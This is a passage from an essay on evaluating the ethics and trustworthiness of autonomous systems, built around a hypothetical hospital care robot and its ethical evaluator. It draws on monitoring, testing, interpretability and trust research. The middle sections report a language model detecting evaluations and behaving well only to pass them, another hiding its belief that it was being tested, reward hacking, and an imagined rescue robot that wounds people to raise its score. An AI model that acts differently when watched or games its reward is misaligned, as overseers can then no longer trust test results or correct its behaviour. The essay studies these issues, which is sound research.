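- *Similar customers.* Customers in the same five-year age bracket, with monthly incomes no more than $100 apart, get the same decision on loans no more than $5,000 apart.
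- *Privacy.* The system receives only information that the customer also gives to the tax agency.

Suppose the monitor sees these three decisions, and the relevant age bracket runs from 30 to 34:

| Customer | Age | Monthly income | Loan | Payment as share of income | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 31 | $4,000 | $190,000 | 28.5% | Refused |
| Ben | 33 | $4,050 | $210,000 | 31.1% | Refused |
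| Carla | 34 | $4,100 | $212,000 | 31.0% | Granted |

The bank's refusal of Ana breaks the affordability norm, and the monitor can tell this from her record alone. The same norm allows the bank to refuse Ben, but he and Carla count as similar, so giving them different decisions breaks the norm on similar customers. To detect this, the monitor has to search through past decisions as Henzinger's monitors do, which takes a lot of computation. Aler Tubella and colleagues therefore distinguish norms that are easy to build into a system from norms that are easy to monitor.

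The norms can also have unintended consequences. Suppose people in one age bracket apply for the same loan, with payments of $1,200 a month, and their monthly incomes run from $3,000 to $6,000 in steps of $100. Each applicant must get the same decision as the one with the next-highest income, so the bank has to grant all the loans or refuse them all. The affordability norm requires it to lend to the person earning $6,000, who would pay 20% of their income, so it must also lend to the person earning $3,000, who would pay 40%. Aler Tubella and colleagues offer the figures only as illustrations, but the example shows that people need to check norms together as well as individually.

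Some limits on the monitor's knowledge are deliberate. In one of the paper's cases, a couple expecting a child plan to work part-time, which would cut their income to 75% of its present level. If their payments are 28% of their income now, they would be about 37% afterwards. The affordability norm requires the bank to grant the loan on their present income, and the privacy norm keeps the plan out of the system. The monitor would find no fault, although the couple may be unable to afford the loan. Whether this is a failure depends on how much privacy matters compared with the risk of debt.

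The monitor also cannot detect the system's reason for a decision. If no similar customer had applied, refusing Ben would not have broken any norm, even if the system had refused him because his address suggested his ethnic origin. The monitor cannot tell whether Ben's stated income is true without another source of information. The paper sketches the method but does not test it, and leaves a formal language for the requirements to future work.

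### Asserting what one knows to be false

Some moral judgements depend on what the agent knew. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) gives logical formulas for two of them. In these formulas, knows(*x*, *p*) means that agent *x*'s store of knowledge represents *p* as known, even if *p* is false. ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not".

An agent is dishonest if it asserts *p* while representing *p* as false:

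says(*x*, *p*) ∧ knows(*x*, ¬*p*)

An agent knowingly does what is forbidden if it performs action *a* while representing *a* as not permitted:

does(*x*, *a*) ∧ knows(*x*, ¬may(*x*, *a*))

Sifakis contrasts this with an agent that does the same thing without representing the prohibition:

does(*x*, *a*) ∧ ¬knows(*x*, ¬may(*x*, *a*))

Suppose two care robots receive a message that the kitchen has new snacks. One stores the message, but a software fault makes the other lose it. When a patient asks them for a snack, both reply that there are none left. A Glass Box would give them the same evaluation because their inputs and outputs are the same. But the formula for dishonesty applies only to the robot that stored the message, since the other is mistaken.

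Further requests might distinguish the two robots. If the nurse asked each to fetch a snack, the first might go straight to the kitchen. A single false statement is therefore weak evidence of dishonesty, while a pattern of behaviour can be much stronger. Even a pattern is inconclusive if the system can adjust its later behaviour to fit its earlier statement.

The formulas are only a first approximation, and Sifakis presents them as illustrations rather than a full account of responsibility. A robot that reads a fairy tale aloud is not dishonest, even though it asserts many things it represents as false, and a robot can mislead a patient using only true statements. The predicate may(*x*, *a*) is false both when a norm forbids the action and when no norm authorises it, so an agent could "knowingly violate" its norms by doing something harmless that nobody had thought to authorise.

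### Lies and violations without ethical reasoning

The formula for dishonesty contains no moral terms, so it can apply to a system that makes decisions. For example, a meal planner might store lunchtime as 1:00 but tell patients that lunch is at 12:45, because an engineer found that this made them arrive on time. The planner meets the formula because it asserts something it represents as false, even though it has no representation of honesty or of the patients' right to the truth. Many people would say that the engineer, not the planner, deceived the patients. The formula can't settle whether they are right, since it describes only the planner.

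To violate a norm knowingly, a system must represent the action as not permitted. A planner that contains only times and dishes cannot do this, so any norm it breaks, it breaks unknowingly. A planner with an access-control list is a harder case, because it may represent that a visitor has no permission to see a file without representing this as a moral matter. If it shows the file anyway, it commits a knowing violation, but only in the sense that it breaks a rule it has stored.

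Suppose the evaluator represents a disclosure as forbidden but can only report, and the planner makes the disclosure without that knowledge. Neither satisfies both parts of the formula alone, but if *x* stands for the combined system, both parts may be true. Adding the evaluator would then have turned an unknowing violation into a knowing one without changing what happens to the patient.

Sifakis's formulas do not cover intention. Intending to deceive roughly means aiming to produce a false belief, and a system could arguably do this without moral concepts. For example, a planner might search for ways to get a patient to exercise and choose a false promise because its model predicts that the patient will believe it. The patient's false belief would be a step in the plan. A robot that plays a recorded sentence at a set time has no such plan, even if the sentence is false.

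Sifakis uses the term "ethical violation" only for decisions that knowingly break moral norms. He therefore classes a fatal crash in which Tesla's Autopilot failed to recognise an oncoming truck as a safety failure, with no evidence that the system made an ethical decision. This describes the software reasonably, but an evaluator that looked only for knowing violations would miss many wrongs. If a robot discloses a patient's results to a visitor, the patient loses the same privacy whether or not the robot had represented the prohibition. The evaluator should block the disclosure in either case. The cause matters more afterwards, because a robot that lacked the relevant fact needs better information, while one that disregarded it needs a different way of deciding.

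### Tests derived from ethical theories

Before a system goes into use, a tester can put it in situations chosen to reveal moral faults. The tester needs a *test oracle*, which is a procedure for deciding whether the system has passed. Akintunde, Brandão and colleagues, in *On Testing Ethical Autonomous Decision-Making*, propose oracles for three kinds of ethical theory:

- For *deontological ethics*, which judges actions by duties, the oracle gives each action a value. It compares the system's last action with the ideal action in the same situation, and the system passes if the difference is no more than a tolerance ε.
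- For *consequentialism*, which judges actions by their results, the oracle values a whole sequence of actions by its effects on everyone involved. It again allows a difference of up to ε from the ideal.
- For *virtue ethics*, which judges an agent by its character, the oracle compares the system's behaviour with that of a "robotic saint", such as an idealised driver reconstructed from driving records. One version checks how close the two are, and another checks whether the system gets closer over time.

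Akintunde and colleagues give the example of a driverless car in the path of an ambulance. Under the deontological oracle, failing to give way has a value of −1, damaging another car −0.5 and hitting a person −2. Suppose the car could give way only by damaging another car, and it blocks the ambulance instead. The ideal action has a value of −0.5 and the actual one −1, so the difference is 0.5. They count this as a failure, so ε must be less than 0.5. If the car could give way only by hitting a pedestrian, blocking the ambulance would be the ideal action, so the difference would be zero and the car would pass.

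The verdict depends on these values and on the tolerance, much as the consequence engine's choice depended on its weights. It also depends on how the tester describes the actions. The deontological oracle assigns a value to each action without a model of the surroundings, so "give way" and "give way by hitting a parked car" have to count as different actions.

Akintunde and colleagues expect people to disagree about an autonomous system's ethical choices. In their design, a search program looks for situations in which duties conflict, and stakeholders review a sample of the system's passes and failures. When someone rejects a verdict, a learning program adjusts the oracle that produced it. The process ends when that person accepts the verdicts, even if the system still fails some tests. Different stakeholders may end up with different oracles, which they can use to discuss their disagreements.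 The paper is an initial proposal and reports no tests of a real system.

These are *black-box* tests, meaning the tester sees only inputs and outputs. They could show that a robot tends to give false answers about snacks, but they couldn't directly show whether it internally represents those answers as false.

### Testing a copy in a simulated world

Tests before deployment may not remain valid for a system that goes on learning. Arnold and Scheutz therefore propose an *ethical core*, a layer of software that keeps testing a system while it is in use. It runs beneath the system, which cannot detect or alter it, and works as follows:

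1. At irregular intervals, the core matches a simulated environment to the system's real surroundings.
2. It copies the system and connects the copy to the simulation. The original continues its normal work.
3. A scenario generator confronts the copy with a moral problem for which the core already has an acceptable answer.
4. If the copy responds acceptably, the core ends the test. If it does not, the core shuts down the copy and the original, using a simple backup program to bring the original to a safe stop.

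In one thought experiment, a rescue robot earns its score by reporting the locations of wounded people, and it learns that it can find more of them by wounding healthy people. An emergency stop button would help only after someone noticed an attack. The ethical core might catch a copy of the robot attacking a simulated person before the real robot hurt anyone.

Arnold and Scheutz acknowledge that passing the test does not guarantee ethical behaviour, and they would prefer to verify a system with explicit ethical principles. The simulation has to resemble the situations the system will face, and the generator has to produce the right problems. It also needs to have the acceptable answers. These are easy to specify when a robot wounds people, but much harder for the patient in pain, which Scheutz gives as a case where human judgement varies.

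The proposal also relies on the copy being unable to tell that it is in a test. Arnold and Scheutz argue that a generator can easily construct a problem together with its solution, while the system would find it hard to work out the solution from what it perceives. But a system that recognises a test may only need to behave cautiously until the test ends. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the rate of misaligned behaviour measured in Anthropic's tests of its language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell to 0% because the model had become better at detecting evaluations and chose the most ethical action to pass them.

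### Reading a network's internal states

If a system has an explicit store of knowledge, an evaluator can look up whether it represents a statement as false. A neural network has no such store and instead works with *activations*, long rows of numbers that it computes as it processes an input. Many language models also write out their reasoning, which an evaluator can read, but *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why Anthropic expects this written reasoning to become less informative. As models grow more capable, they may do more of their thinking without writing it out. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

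One alternative is to translate the activations into ordinary language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues do this with two further language models in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). One model turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the original activation.

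In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, descriptions of what the model represented internally revealed cases in which it believed it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers supported their findings with independent methods. Such checks matter because the training does not directly reward faithful descriptions. A description might allow a good reconstruction and still contain false statements about what the model represents.

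Other methods detect particular concepts or kinds of behaviour. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present preliminary results from an improved tool for reading out the concepts that a model represents partway through its processing. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by cheating at the task. It also describes detectors that pick up this signal in real time. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in the result. The signal also does not meet Sifakis's condition for a knowing violation, because the model might represent that it is taking a shortcut without representing that anyone has forbidden it.

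Lindsey reports that translating activations into text is proving workable, though fully explaining how a model works remains difficult. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such translations in its operations, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. *Technical primer* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, warns that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits poorly understood. For now, an evaluator might use a reading of internal states as a reason to investigate, but treating the absence of a warning as evidence of honesty would be risky.

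Changing a model's internal state can provide stronger evidence than reading it. Researchers subtracted a pattern associated with awareness of being tested from Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations. This only partly suppressed the awareness, but the rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. This suggests that the model had been using the information as well as representing it. To show that a model had knowingly broken a norm, an investigator would want similar evidence about its representation of the norm.

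## Safety and ethics as dimensions of trust

*Who to Trust, How and Why* (Duenser and Douglas, 2023) treats trust as a person's attitude and *trustworthiness* as a property of the system. A person may therefore trust a system that does not deserve it, or distrust one that does. For example, a nurse who overestimates a care robot may leave it with a patient it cannot look after, while a nurse who underestimates it may spend hours on work the robot does well.

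*Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes the trust people report from how they act. In one cross-cultural study it cites, participants reported trusting AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet changed their judgements by similar amounts after hearing from either. A questionnaire about the care robot therefore measures patients' opinion of it, but is weak evidence of how they will behave around it and even weaker evidence of how the robot will behave.

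### Capacity trust and moral trust

At a seminar recorded in *Ethics and Trust* (Fisher, List and colleagues, 2019), the psychologist Bertram Malle divided trust in robots into two kinds. *Capacity trust* is the belief that a robot is capable and reliable, and *moral trust* is the belief that it is sincere and ethical.

Malle and Daniel Ullman developed this division through a series of studies, summarised in *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)* (Malle and Ullman, 2023). They first asked people to place 62 words and phrases, such as "skilled" and "honest", on a scale. One end stood for trusting an agent to complete a task and the other for trusting it not to put you at risk. They expected two groups of words but found four: capable, reliable, ethical and sincere. In a second study, people sorted 32 terms into bins with those four labels or a bin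 for everything else. For the top terms in each bin, between 51% and 88% of people agreed on the placement.

The resulting questionnaire had four terms for each dimension. Ullman and Malle tested whether its scores change with a robot's behaviour in *Measuring Gains and Losses in Human-Robot Trust*. They analysed answers from 759 people, each of whom read about a robot in one of four settings and rated it from 0 to 7 on all 16 terms. In one version, an airport robot chose suspicious travellers for full-body searches. Participants then read that a month later the robot was disregarding the airport's procedures, and rated it again.

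Ratings of reliability rose and fell with ratings of capability, and ratings of ethics rose and fell with ratings of sincerity. The experiment therefore supported two dimensions better than four. But it was not a fair test of all four, because the descriptions meant to change the robot's capability or sincerity had little effect on any rating.

Ullman later asked 92 people to sort 41 terms into as many groups as they liked, from two to six, and to name the groups themselves. The names and groupings suggested five dimensions. "Sincere" became "transparent", "capable" became "competent", and benevolence was new. *Tactile interaction with social robots influences attitudes and behaviour* (2024) lists the terms in the revised questionnaire:

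| Kind of trust | Dimension | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Performance (formerly capacity) | Reliable | reliable, predictable, dependable, consistent |
| Performance | Competent | competent, skilled, capable, meticulous |
| Moral | Ethical | ethical, principled, moral, has integrity |
| Moral | Transparent | transparent, genuine, sincere, candid |
| Moral | Benevolent | benevolent, kind, considerate, has goodwill |

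The evidence for two kinds of trust is stronger than for five dimensions. In a further experiment by Ullman, benevolence scores responded most to information about kindness, as they should. But when people rate a particular robot, the five scores correlate highly, and statistical analysis usually finds only two factors. Malle and Ullman suggest that people may draw finer distinctions among the five ideas than among robots.

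*Towards a Participatory and Social Justice-Oriented Measure of Human-Robot Trust* (2024) objects that participants in the validation studies read sentences about robots, so the questionnaire may not work when people meet one. HRI Scale Database's *Multdimensional Measure of Trust* (2024) finds that the paper on the revised version follows only 23% of the database's guidelines for reporting how a scale was developed, though it notes that much of the missing information is in Ullman's dissertation.

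### What a system without ethical reasoning can earn

At the same seminar, the philosopher Kai Spiekermann distinguished trust in reliability from trust in commitment. People trust a car to complete a journey because it is well built, whereas they trust a friend because they expect the friend to be committed to them. They are disappointed if the car breaks down but feel betrayed if the friend lets them down.

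The philosopher Andreas Matthias distinguished trust in a process, which certification can support, from trust in shared values. Trust in shared values requires the robot's values to match those of the individual user, so that the robot treats the user as an end and not merely as a means. Matthias doubted that the technology industry could achieve this under its current economics.

The two distinctions overlap but are not identical. For example, a neighbour may be committed to watering someone's plants while sharing few of their values, and a friend who shares all their values may still forget to water the plants.

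The meal planner can earn trust in its capacity, its reliability and the process that produced it. All three depend on how well it works and how carefully people built and tested it. It cannot earn trust in its commitment to the patient, because it has no such commitment. A patient who feels betrayed when it refuses a snack may have a legitimate complaint against the hospital, which did make a commitment.

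In the talk *Could Generative Language Models Have Moral Trustworthiness?*, Malle lists what a system would need to have each moral attribute of trustworthiness. To be ethical, it would have to represent the norms of a particular community and context, and update them from feedback. To be benevolent, it would need abilities such as taking another person's perspective. A planner that contains only times and dishes meets neither requirement. But transparency requires self-monitoring, explanation and truthfulness, and the planner could have a little of each. For example, it could tell the patient the real reason it refused, which is that lunch is over.

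According to Everett and colleagues, some philosophers hold that trust requires good will or a response to commitments, so people can rely on an AI system, as they rely on a chair, but cannot trust it. Many people nevertheless find it natural to talk of trusting AI. Malle reports that about 20% of people will not judge robots on moral trustworthiness, and that refusals are more common for simpler robots. The questionnaire lets these people answer "Does Not Fit".

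A robot can also attract moral trust it has not earned. A working group at the seminar warned that a robot's gaze can suggest that it understands a speaker when it does not. If designers gave the meal planner a gentle voice, patients might rate it as kind even while it kept refusing them food based on the time of day.

### Behavioural and cognitive properties

Sifakis classifies the properties that make a system trustworthy in a table with two columns. *Behavioural properties* concern what a system does, and an observer can define them from its inputs and outputs. *Cognitive properties* concern the knowledge and reasoning behind its decisions. In simplified form, the table is:

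| | Behavioural | Cognitive |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding bad outcomes | Safety, security | Decisions respect legal, institutional and moral norms |
| Achieving good outcomes | Functionality, performance, efficiency, ease of use | The system chooses and plans its goals rationally |

"Safety" here has its everyday meaning, not the formal one. For the care robot, not running into patients is safety, keeping intruders out of patients' records is security, and delivering lunch on time is performance. The cognitive column covers whether the robot withholds a patient's results because it recognises a norm against sharing them, and whether its plans make sense given what it knows.

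The columns do not match Malle's two kinds of trust. Planning a good route is a cognitive ability with nothing moral about it, so it would support capacity trust. Moral trust corresponds mainly to the top right cell.

Sifakis illustrates the need for the second column with a driving test. The examiner can assume that a person who passes also understands other drivers' intentions and can make ethical judgements in unexpected situations, but an AI system that passes has shown only that it drives acceptably under the test conditions.

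He places many other reported ethical failures of AI in the first column, along with the Autopilot crash. Racist remarks by a chatbot break a safety requirement, but they alone do not show that the chatbot chose to break a moral rule. A leak of private data is a security failure, as it would be in any older computer system. If such failures counted as ethical ones, he argues, people would also have to call a process scheduler (the software that shares out a computer's processing time) unethical for dividing that time unfairly, which would be absurd.

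The argument succeeds against treating such failures as choices by the system, but the failures may still matter morally. Sifakis accepts that an accident can raise ethical questions about a system's design and supervision. The scheduler seems harmless partly because nobody minds which process waits. If the processes were patients' scans and one group's scans always waited longest, a hospital would have good reason to object, even though the scheduler would still have made no ethical choice.

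### Ethical decisions inside safety

Calling something a safety failure also doesn't settle what counts as safe. In *Ethics and the safety of autonomous systems*, Menon and Alexander (2018) argue that safety engineering involves ethical decisions, including who bears a risk. They imagine driverless cars that cause fewer collisions than human drivers but always hit the smaller pedestrian when a collision is unavoidable. Suppose human drivers hit 50 smaller and 50 larger pedestrians a year, while the cars hit 60 smaller ones and no larger ones. The total falls from 100 to 60, but smaller pedestrians are in more danger, and nobody asked for their consent. Menon and Alexander say that transferring risk in this way needs explicit justification, even when fewer people are hit overall.

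Another decision is how much to reduce risk. A common standard in Britain is that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which roughly means reducing it until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Engineers can estimate that a second glucose sensor would prevent one missed warning a year, and they can estimate its cost. Whether the sensor is worth the money depends on how much a missed warning matters, which is a moral judgement.

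Even a fixed amount of risk reduction can go to different people. Menon and Alexander describe two policies. *Fairness in improvement* aims to reduce every risk by a similar amount, while *fairness in outcome* aims to bring all risks to a similar level, so the greatest comes first. Suppose a ward expects eight serious episodes of low glucose and two serious falls a year, and can afford to prevent two of these events:

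| Policy | Low glucose | Falls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Fairness in improvement | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| Fairness in outcome | 6 | 2 | 8 |

If the events are equally harmful, both policies make the ward equally safe overall. But only the first policy benefits frail patients, who are most likely to fall.

This is consistent with Sifakis's view. People made the ethical decision when they chose the policy, so the robot makes none when it carries out either one. An evaluator that accepted "safe" as a purely technical verdict would miss the decision people made.

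### What an evaluator would measure

Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems*, group the qualities that make a system trustworthy into eight categories, with ethics separate from functionality, reliability, robustness and security. An evaluator of the care robot could work with fewer categories, but it would need different evidence for each:

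| Dimension | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Competence | Share of tasks completed, at each level of difficulty |
| Reliability | Variation in results when the same task recurs |
| Safety | Number and severity of injuries and near misses, for each group of patients |
| Ethics | Compliance with the ward's norms, especially when breaking one would help the robot finish a task |
| Transparency | Agreement between the explanation given and the recorded cause of the decision |
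| Benevolence | Whether the robot acts for the patient's good when no target or rule rewards it |

Even competence is hard to measure. Sifakis reports that AI driving systems may cope with a complex junction but fail at a simpler one. An evaluator therefore has to test easy cases as well as difficult ones, although testers often assume that a system that passes the most difficult cases can handle easier ones.

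Ethics also lacks a clear standard. Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017) observe in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* that robot safety standards have begun to specify what people expect, but it is much less clear where ethical requirements should come from. The British standard BS 8611, for example, sets out the ethical issues designers should consider but does not prescribe how to resolve them. Chance and colleagues found a similar gap in driving, where there are standards for correct conduct on the road, but ethical standards for the decisions behind that conduct were missing or only just emerging.

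Menon and Alexander propose that developers fill this gap with an *ethics case*, a structured argument alongside the safety case that already supports many dangerous systems. Its overall claim is that the system's behaviour is ethically appropriate for the place where people will use it. Five claims support this, each of which an evaluator could check:

1. The engineers followed a professional code of ethics.
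2. They specified the system's ethical rules adequately, and the rules fit local law and norms.
3. The design and the decisions about risk preserve the intent of those rules.
4. The system behaves as the rules require.
5. The engineers have looked for conflicts between the rules and the system's behaviour, and reduced them as far as is reasonably practicable.

For the care robot, test logs could support the fourth claim, while the second would need evidence such as records of consultation with patients. Some conflicts may remain even if the fifth claim holds. Menon and Alexander compare ethics with safety because nobody can guarantee that a system is absolutely safe or absolutely ethical.

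### Four versions of the care robot

Suppose an evaluator gives the robot one score for safety, meaning avoidance of physical harm, and another for ethics, which here covers only privacy, consent and honesty. Four versions of the robot have these scores out of 100:

| Version | Safety | Ethics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and ethical | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| Safe only | 95 | 45 | 70 |
| Ethical only | 45 | 95 | 70 |
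| Neither | 45 | 45 | 45 |

The first robot detects low glucose, brings the snack without bumping into anyone and keeps the reading private. The second is just as good at bringing the snack but reads the glucose level aloud in front of visitors. The third asks for consent and keeps patient information private, but its brakes are faulty and it sometimes runs into patients. The fourth has both faults.

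The second and third robots have the same average, but the hospital should treat them very differently. It could keep the second in use with an evaluator that blocks disclosures, or let it work only when no visitors are present. An ethical evaluator will not help the third robot stop in time, even if it judges the robot's decisions correctly. The third robot needs new brakes and should stay away from patients until it has them.

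A different formula does not solve the problem. Multiplying the two scores or taking the lower one also gives the second and third robots the same overall score. Counting safety twice gives them different scores, about 78 and 62, but then a robot with 78 for both safety and ethics gets about the same overall score as the one that reads out private results.

People's trust can change in the same uneven way. *Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023) describes a laboratory experiment in which 14 people interacted with a small, operator-controlled humanoid robot. After the robot violated their trust, their moral trust was significantly lower than at the start (p = 0.003), while the change in their performance trust was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). The sample is too small to conclude that performance trust was unaffected, but an overall trust score would have hidden any difference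 between the two.

The "ethical only" robot is an odd case because injuring patients is itself a serious moral matter. The label describes how the robot makes decisions. If the hospital knew about the brakes and kept using the robot, the hospital would be acting unethically, however well the robot kept secrets.

### When the dimensions conflict

Suppose a patient becomes confused because of low glucose while a visitor is in the room. The patient needs help at once, but revealing the condition to the visitor would violate the patient's privacy. The evaluator should first look for an action that protects both safety and privacy, such as a silent message to the nurse. If the connection is down, the robot could ask the visitor to fetch someone without saying why. The robot has to choose between safety and privacy only if nobody can come and the visitor has to give the patient sugar.

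In that case the danger plainly outweighs the loss of privacy. In general, which concern takes priority should depend on how large and how likely each harm is. If safety always came first, the robot could announce every reading on the slight chance that a visitor might notice something the nurse had missed. Minimum standards for each dimension help stop good conduct on one from excusing dangerous failures on another, but they don't determine what to do when every available action falls below one of them.

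ALARP, the usual safety standard, cannot settle such conflicts either. Menon and Alexander point out that only benefits to safety count under ALARP, so it cannot justify accepting even a slightly higher physical risk for the sake of something else. If the hospital accepts such a risk to protect privacy, it has to defend the decision on other grounds, and the ethics case is a natural place to do so.

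An ethical rule can also conflict with the robot's lower-level software. The working group on practical systems in Fisher and colleagues notes that many robots give obstacle avoidance priority over explicit reasoning. The consequence engine that saved a person by steering a robot into their path would fail on such a robot, because the lower-level software would make it swerve to avoid the collision.

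The working group recommends looking for conflicts during design, but expects some to appear only in use. When one does, the robot needs a safe fallback or, if there is none, another way to choose, possibly at random. Ideally, people then update the norms to reflect how they resolved the conflict. Choosing at random is hard to defend in the case of the confused patient, where one option is clearly better, but is more reasonable when the options are equally bad.

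### Trust in the robot and trust in its evaluator

Good results from a planner and evaluator working together do not show how much each contributed. Suppose one planner proposes a wrongful action in 200 of every 10,000 decisions and its evaluator stops 190 of them. Another planner has no evaluator and proposes only ten. Patients experience ten wrongful actions in either case, but if the evaluator breaks down, the first planner will cause 200. Staff therefore need to record how often the evaluator intervenes, as well as any harm.

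Even a perfect record under supervision would not justify moral trust in the planner. According to Sifakis, when an external mechanism prevents a system from doing something forbidden, this does not show that the system recognises the prohibition. The evaluator needs its own assessment, covering how many wrongful actions it misses, how often it blocks good ones and whether its standard is sound.

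Telling people about the evaluator could raise or lower their trust. Duenser and Douglas describe *procedural trust*, which rests on rules and controls that limit the risk of trusting someone. They add that a control can make the controlled party seem less trustworthy, since good behaviour may look like a response to the control. Patients who learn that an evaluator monitors the care robot might trust the combined system more and the planner less.

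There is little direct evidence on how ethical evaluation by an external agent affects trust in an autonomous system. The University of Tokyo's *Faculty news* lists an online experiment by Naomi Aoki. According to its title, assurance that "humans are still in the decision loop" is important for public trust in AI. People may react differently to supervision by software.

In *Capable but Amoral?*, Tolmeijer, Christen and colleagues (2022) asked people to make ethical decisions about drone missions in defence and in search and rescue. A human or AI expert either advised them or made a decision that they could veto. They rated the AI as more capable and the human as somewhat more morally trustworthy, and accepted the AI's recommendations and decisions more often. Participants always had the final say, so the experiment cannot show how trust would change without supervision. A better test would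 show people identical behaviour by the care robot, tell only some of them about the evaluator, and ask them to rate the planner and the combined system separately.

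## Whether the combined system acts ethically

The care robot's planner refuses the hungry patient, the evaluator overrules it, and the patient gets the snack. Someone who says that the robot and its evaluator "acted ethically" may be making any of four claims:

- The *permissibility claim* is that the combined system's actions are morally permissible.
- The *responsiveness claim* is that the combined system responds reliably to moral reasons, so its behaviour changes in the right way when the morally relevant facts change.
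- The *agency claim* is that the combined system is a moral agent, as a normal adult human is.
- The *transfer claim* is that the planner has itself become ethical now that an evaluator supervises it.

### How the four claims come apart

Permissible behaviour does not establish responsiveness. For example, a fault might make the robot give an approved snack to everyone who asks. If everyone who asks in a given week happens to have low glucose, all its actions that week are permissible. But the robot is not responding to anyone's glucose, and it would give the same snack to a patient who ought to wait for dinner.

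A system can also respond to moral reasons without being a moral agent. Winfield, writing for Robohub, argues that his robot with a consequence engine reasons about ethics and is an explicit ethical agent in Moor's sense. But he calls it an "ethical zombie", because fixed rules compel its decisions and it cannot justify them afterwards. Similarly, an evaluator with nine rules has a little of something like moral cognition but hardly makes choices. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) describes the opposite case. Many animals can make choices, which is all the paper means by free will, but they largely lack the moral cognition that moral agency also requires.

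The agency claim also does not imply the transfer claim. Even if a hospital is a moral agent, as some philosophers think organisations can be, that does not make its payroll software one.

The later claims do not guarantee the earlier ones, so the claims do not form a single scale. For example, a nurse is a moral agent but can still treat a patient badly.

### An argument for responsiveness

The responsiveness claim says more than that the patient got the right treatment, but it does not require the robot to have a mind like a nurse's. The argument for it has three premises:

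1. The combined system's actions meet the moral standard.
2. They do so because of a moral evaluation.
3. If a system's actions meet the moral standard because of a moral evaluation, the system acts ethically.

It follows that the combined system acts ethically. In this argument, "acts ethically" means only that the system responds reliably to moral reasons.

Tests can support the first premise, but only for situations the rules cover. The rules don't cover the drowsy patient who never asks for food. The standard also has to be sound, unlike the one used by the hospital that ranked its patients by wealth.

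The second premise depends on the word "because". When the evaluator overrules a refusal, its role is clear, since the patient would otherwise not have received what they requested. On an ordinary afternoon, when the patient's glucose is normal, the planner refuses the request because lunch is over, and the evaluator agrees. The patient would have received the same answer without any evaluation.

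In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza deal with such cases by looking at the process that actually produced an action and ignoring any backup that would have stepped in if needed. On this approach, the evaluator's role depends on when it runs. If it runs only when an alarm sounds, the refusal comes from the timetable alone. If it checks every decision before the robot acts, its approval helps produce the refusal, just as an editor's approval helps get an unchanged article into print. SLEEC@run.time meets this condition because it imposes the duty to explain whenever a patient asks for food outside mealtime, whatever the planner has proposed.

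*Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024) presents a learning agent with the connection built in. A filter uses rules like those in GRACE's moral module to remove impermissible actions. Anyone who can read the rules can trace a decision back to the fact behind it. The paper describes it as intuitively convincing that an agent acting on such rules has good reasons for its moral decisions. Critics could accept everything about the filter but still deny that the agent *has* these reasons, because they may think having a reason requires more than a rule that mentions it.

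A tester who cannot see a system's rules has to rely on its behaviour. *Doing the right thing for the right reason* (2023) proposes making an action harder and observing whether the agent still performs it. If an agent helps for moral reasons, added difficulty should deter it less from helping than from doing something morally neutral. A tester could move both the snacks and the magazines further from the care robot. The robot would pass if it stopped fetching magazines but kept fetching snacks for patients with low glucose. The paper applied only the first half of the test, making helping harder, to simulated agents trained by reinforcement learning. It draws no conclusion about their moral cognition, because agents that kept helping may simply have been inflexible about everything.

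### Conformity with duty and acting from duty

The third premise is the most disputed. Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) gives the classic reason for doubting it. A shopkeeper charges every customer the same fair price, even a child he could easily cheat, because a reputation for honesty is good for business. He acts *in conformity with* duty but not *from* duty, so Kant concluded that his honesty has no moral worth.

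On ordinary afternoons, the planner resembles Kant's shopkeeper, because its refusal protects the patient's diet but it refuses because of the time. When the evaluator overrules it, the planner is more like someone who does the right thing because they were told to. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* points out that this would not satisfy Kant either, since acting simply because someone said so is not acting from duty.

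For Kant, acting from duty requires a rational will that respects the moral law. A planner connected to a rule engine has no such will, even when the two are considered as one system, so a strict Kantian will reject the third premise if "acts ethically" means acting with moral worth.

The responsiveness claim does not require moral worth, however. Kant complained that conformity without the right motive is precarious, since the shopkeeper might cheat if cheating became profitable. The combined system differs from the shopkeeper because the evaluator would still impose the snack if someone rewrote the meal schedule to make the robot more efficient. The evaluation therefore gives the robot's conduct some of the stability that Kant expected from the motive of duty, without giving it the motive, but only as long as nobody rewrites the evaluator's rules as well.

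### Acting for the right reasons

The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser make a related objection to autonomous weapons, summarised in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons* (Simpson, 2024). They argue that deploying such weapons would be wrong even if the weapons made moral decisions as well as humans do, because they cannot act for the right reasons in matters of life and death. They compare the weapon with a soldier who kills only legitimate targets, but out of racial hatred. Most people would object to deploying him, although his actions look the same as a good soldier's. The philosophers draw on accounts in which acting for a reason requires an attitude, such as believing that something counts in favour of an action, and they argue that machines have no such attitudes.

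They treat this as a strong reason against autonomous weapons, but one that other considerations could outweigh, for instance if the weapons made far fewer mistakes than soldiers. A decision about a snack is usually less serious, though severe hypoglycaemia can kill. If they are right about machines, adding a rule engine to the planner would not help, because the rule engine has no attitudes either, although a nurse acting as the evaluator would have them.

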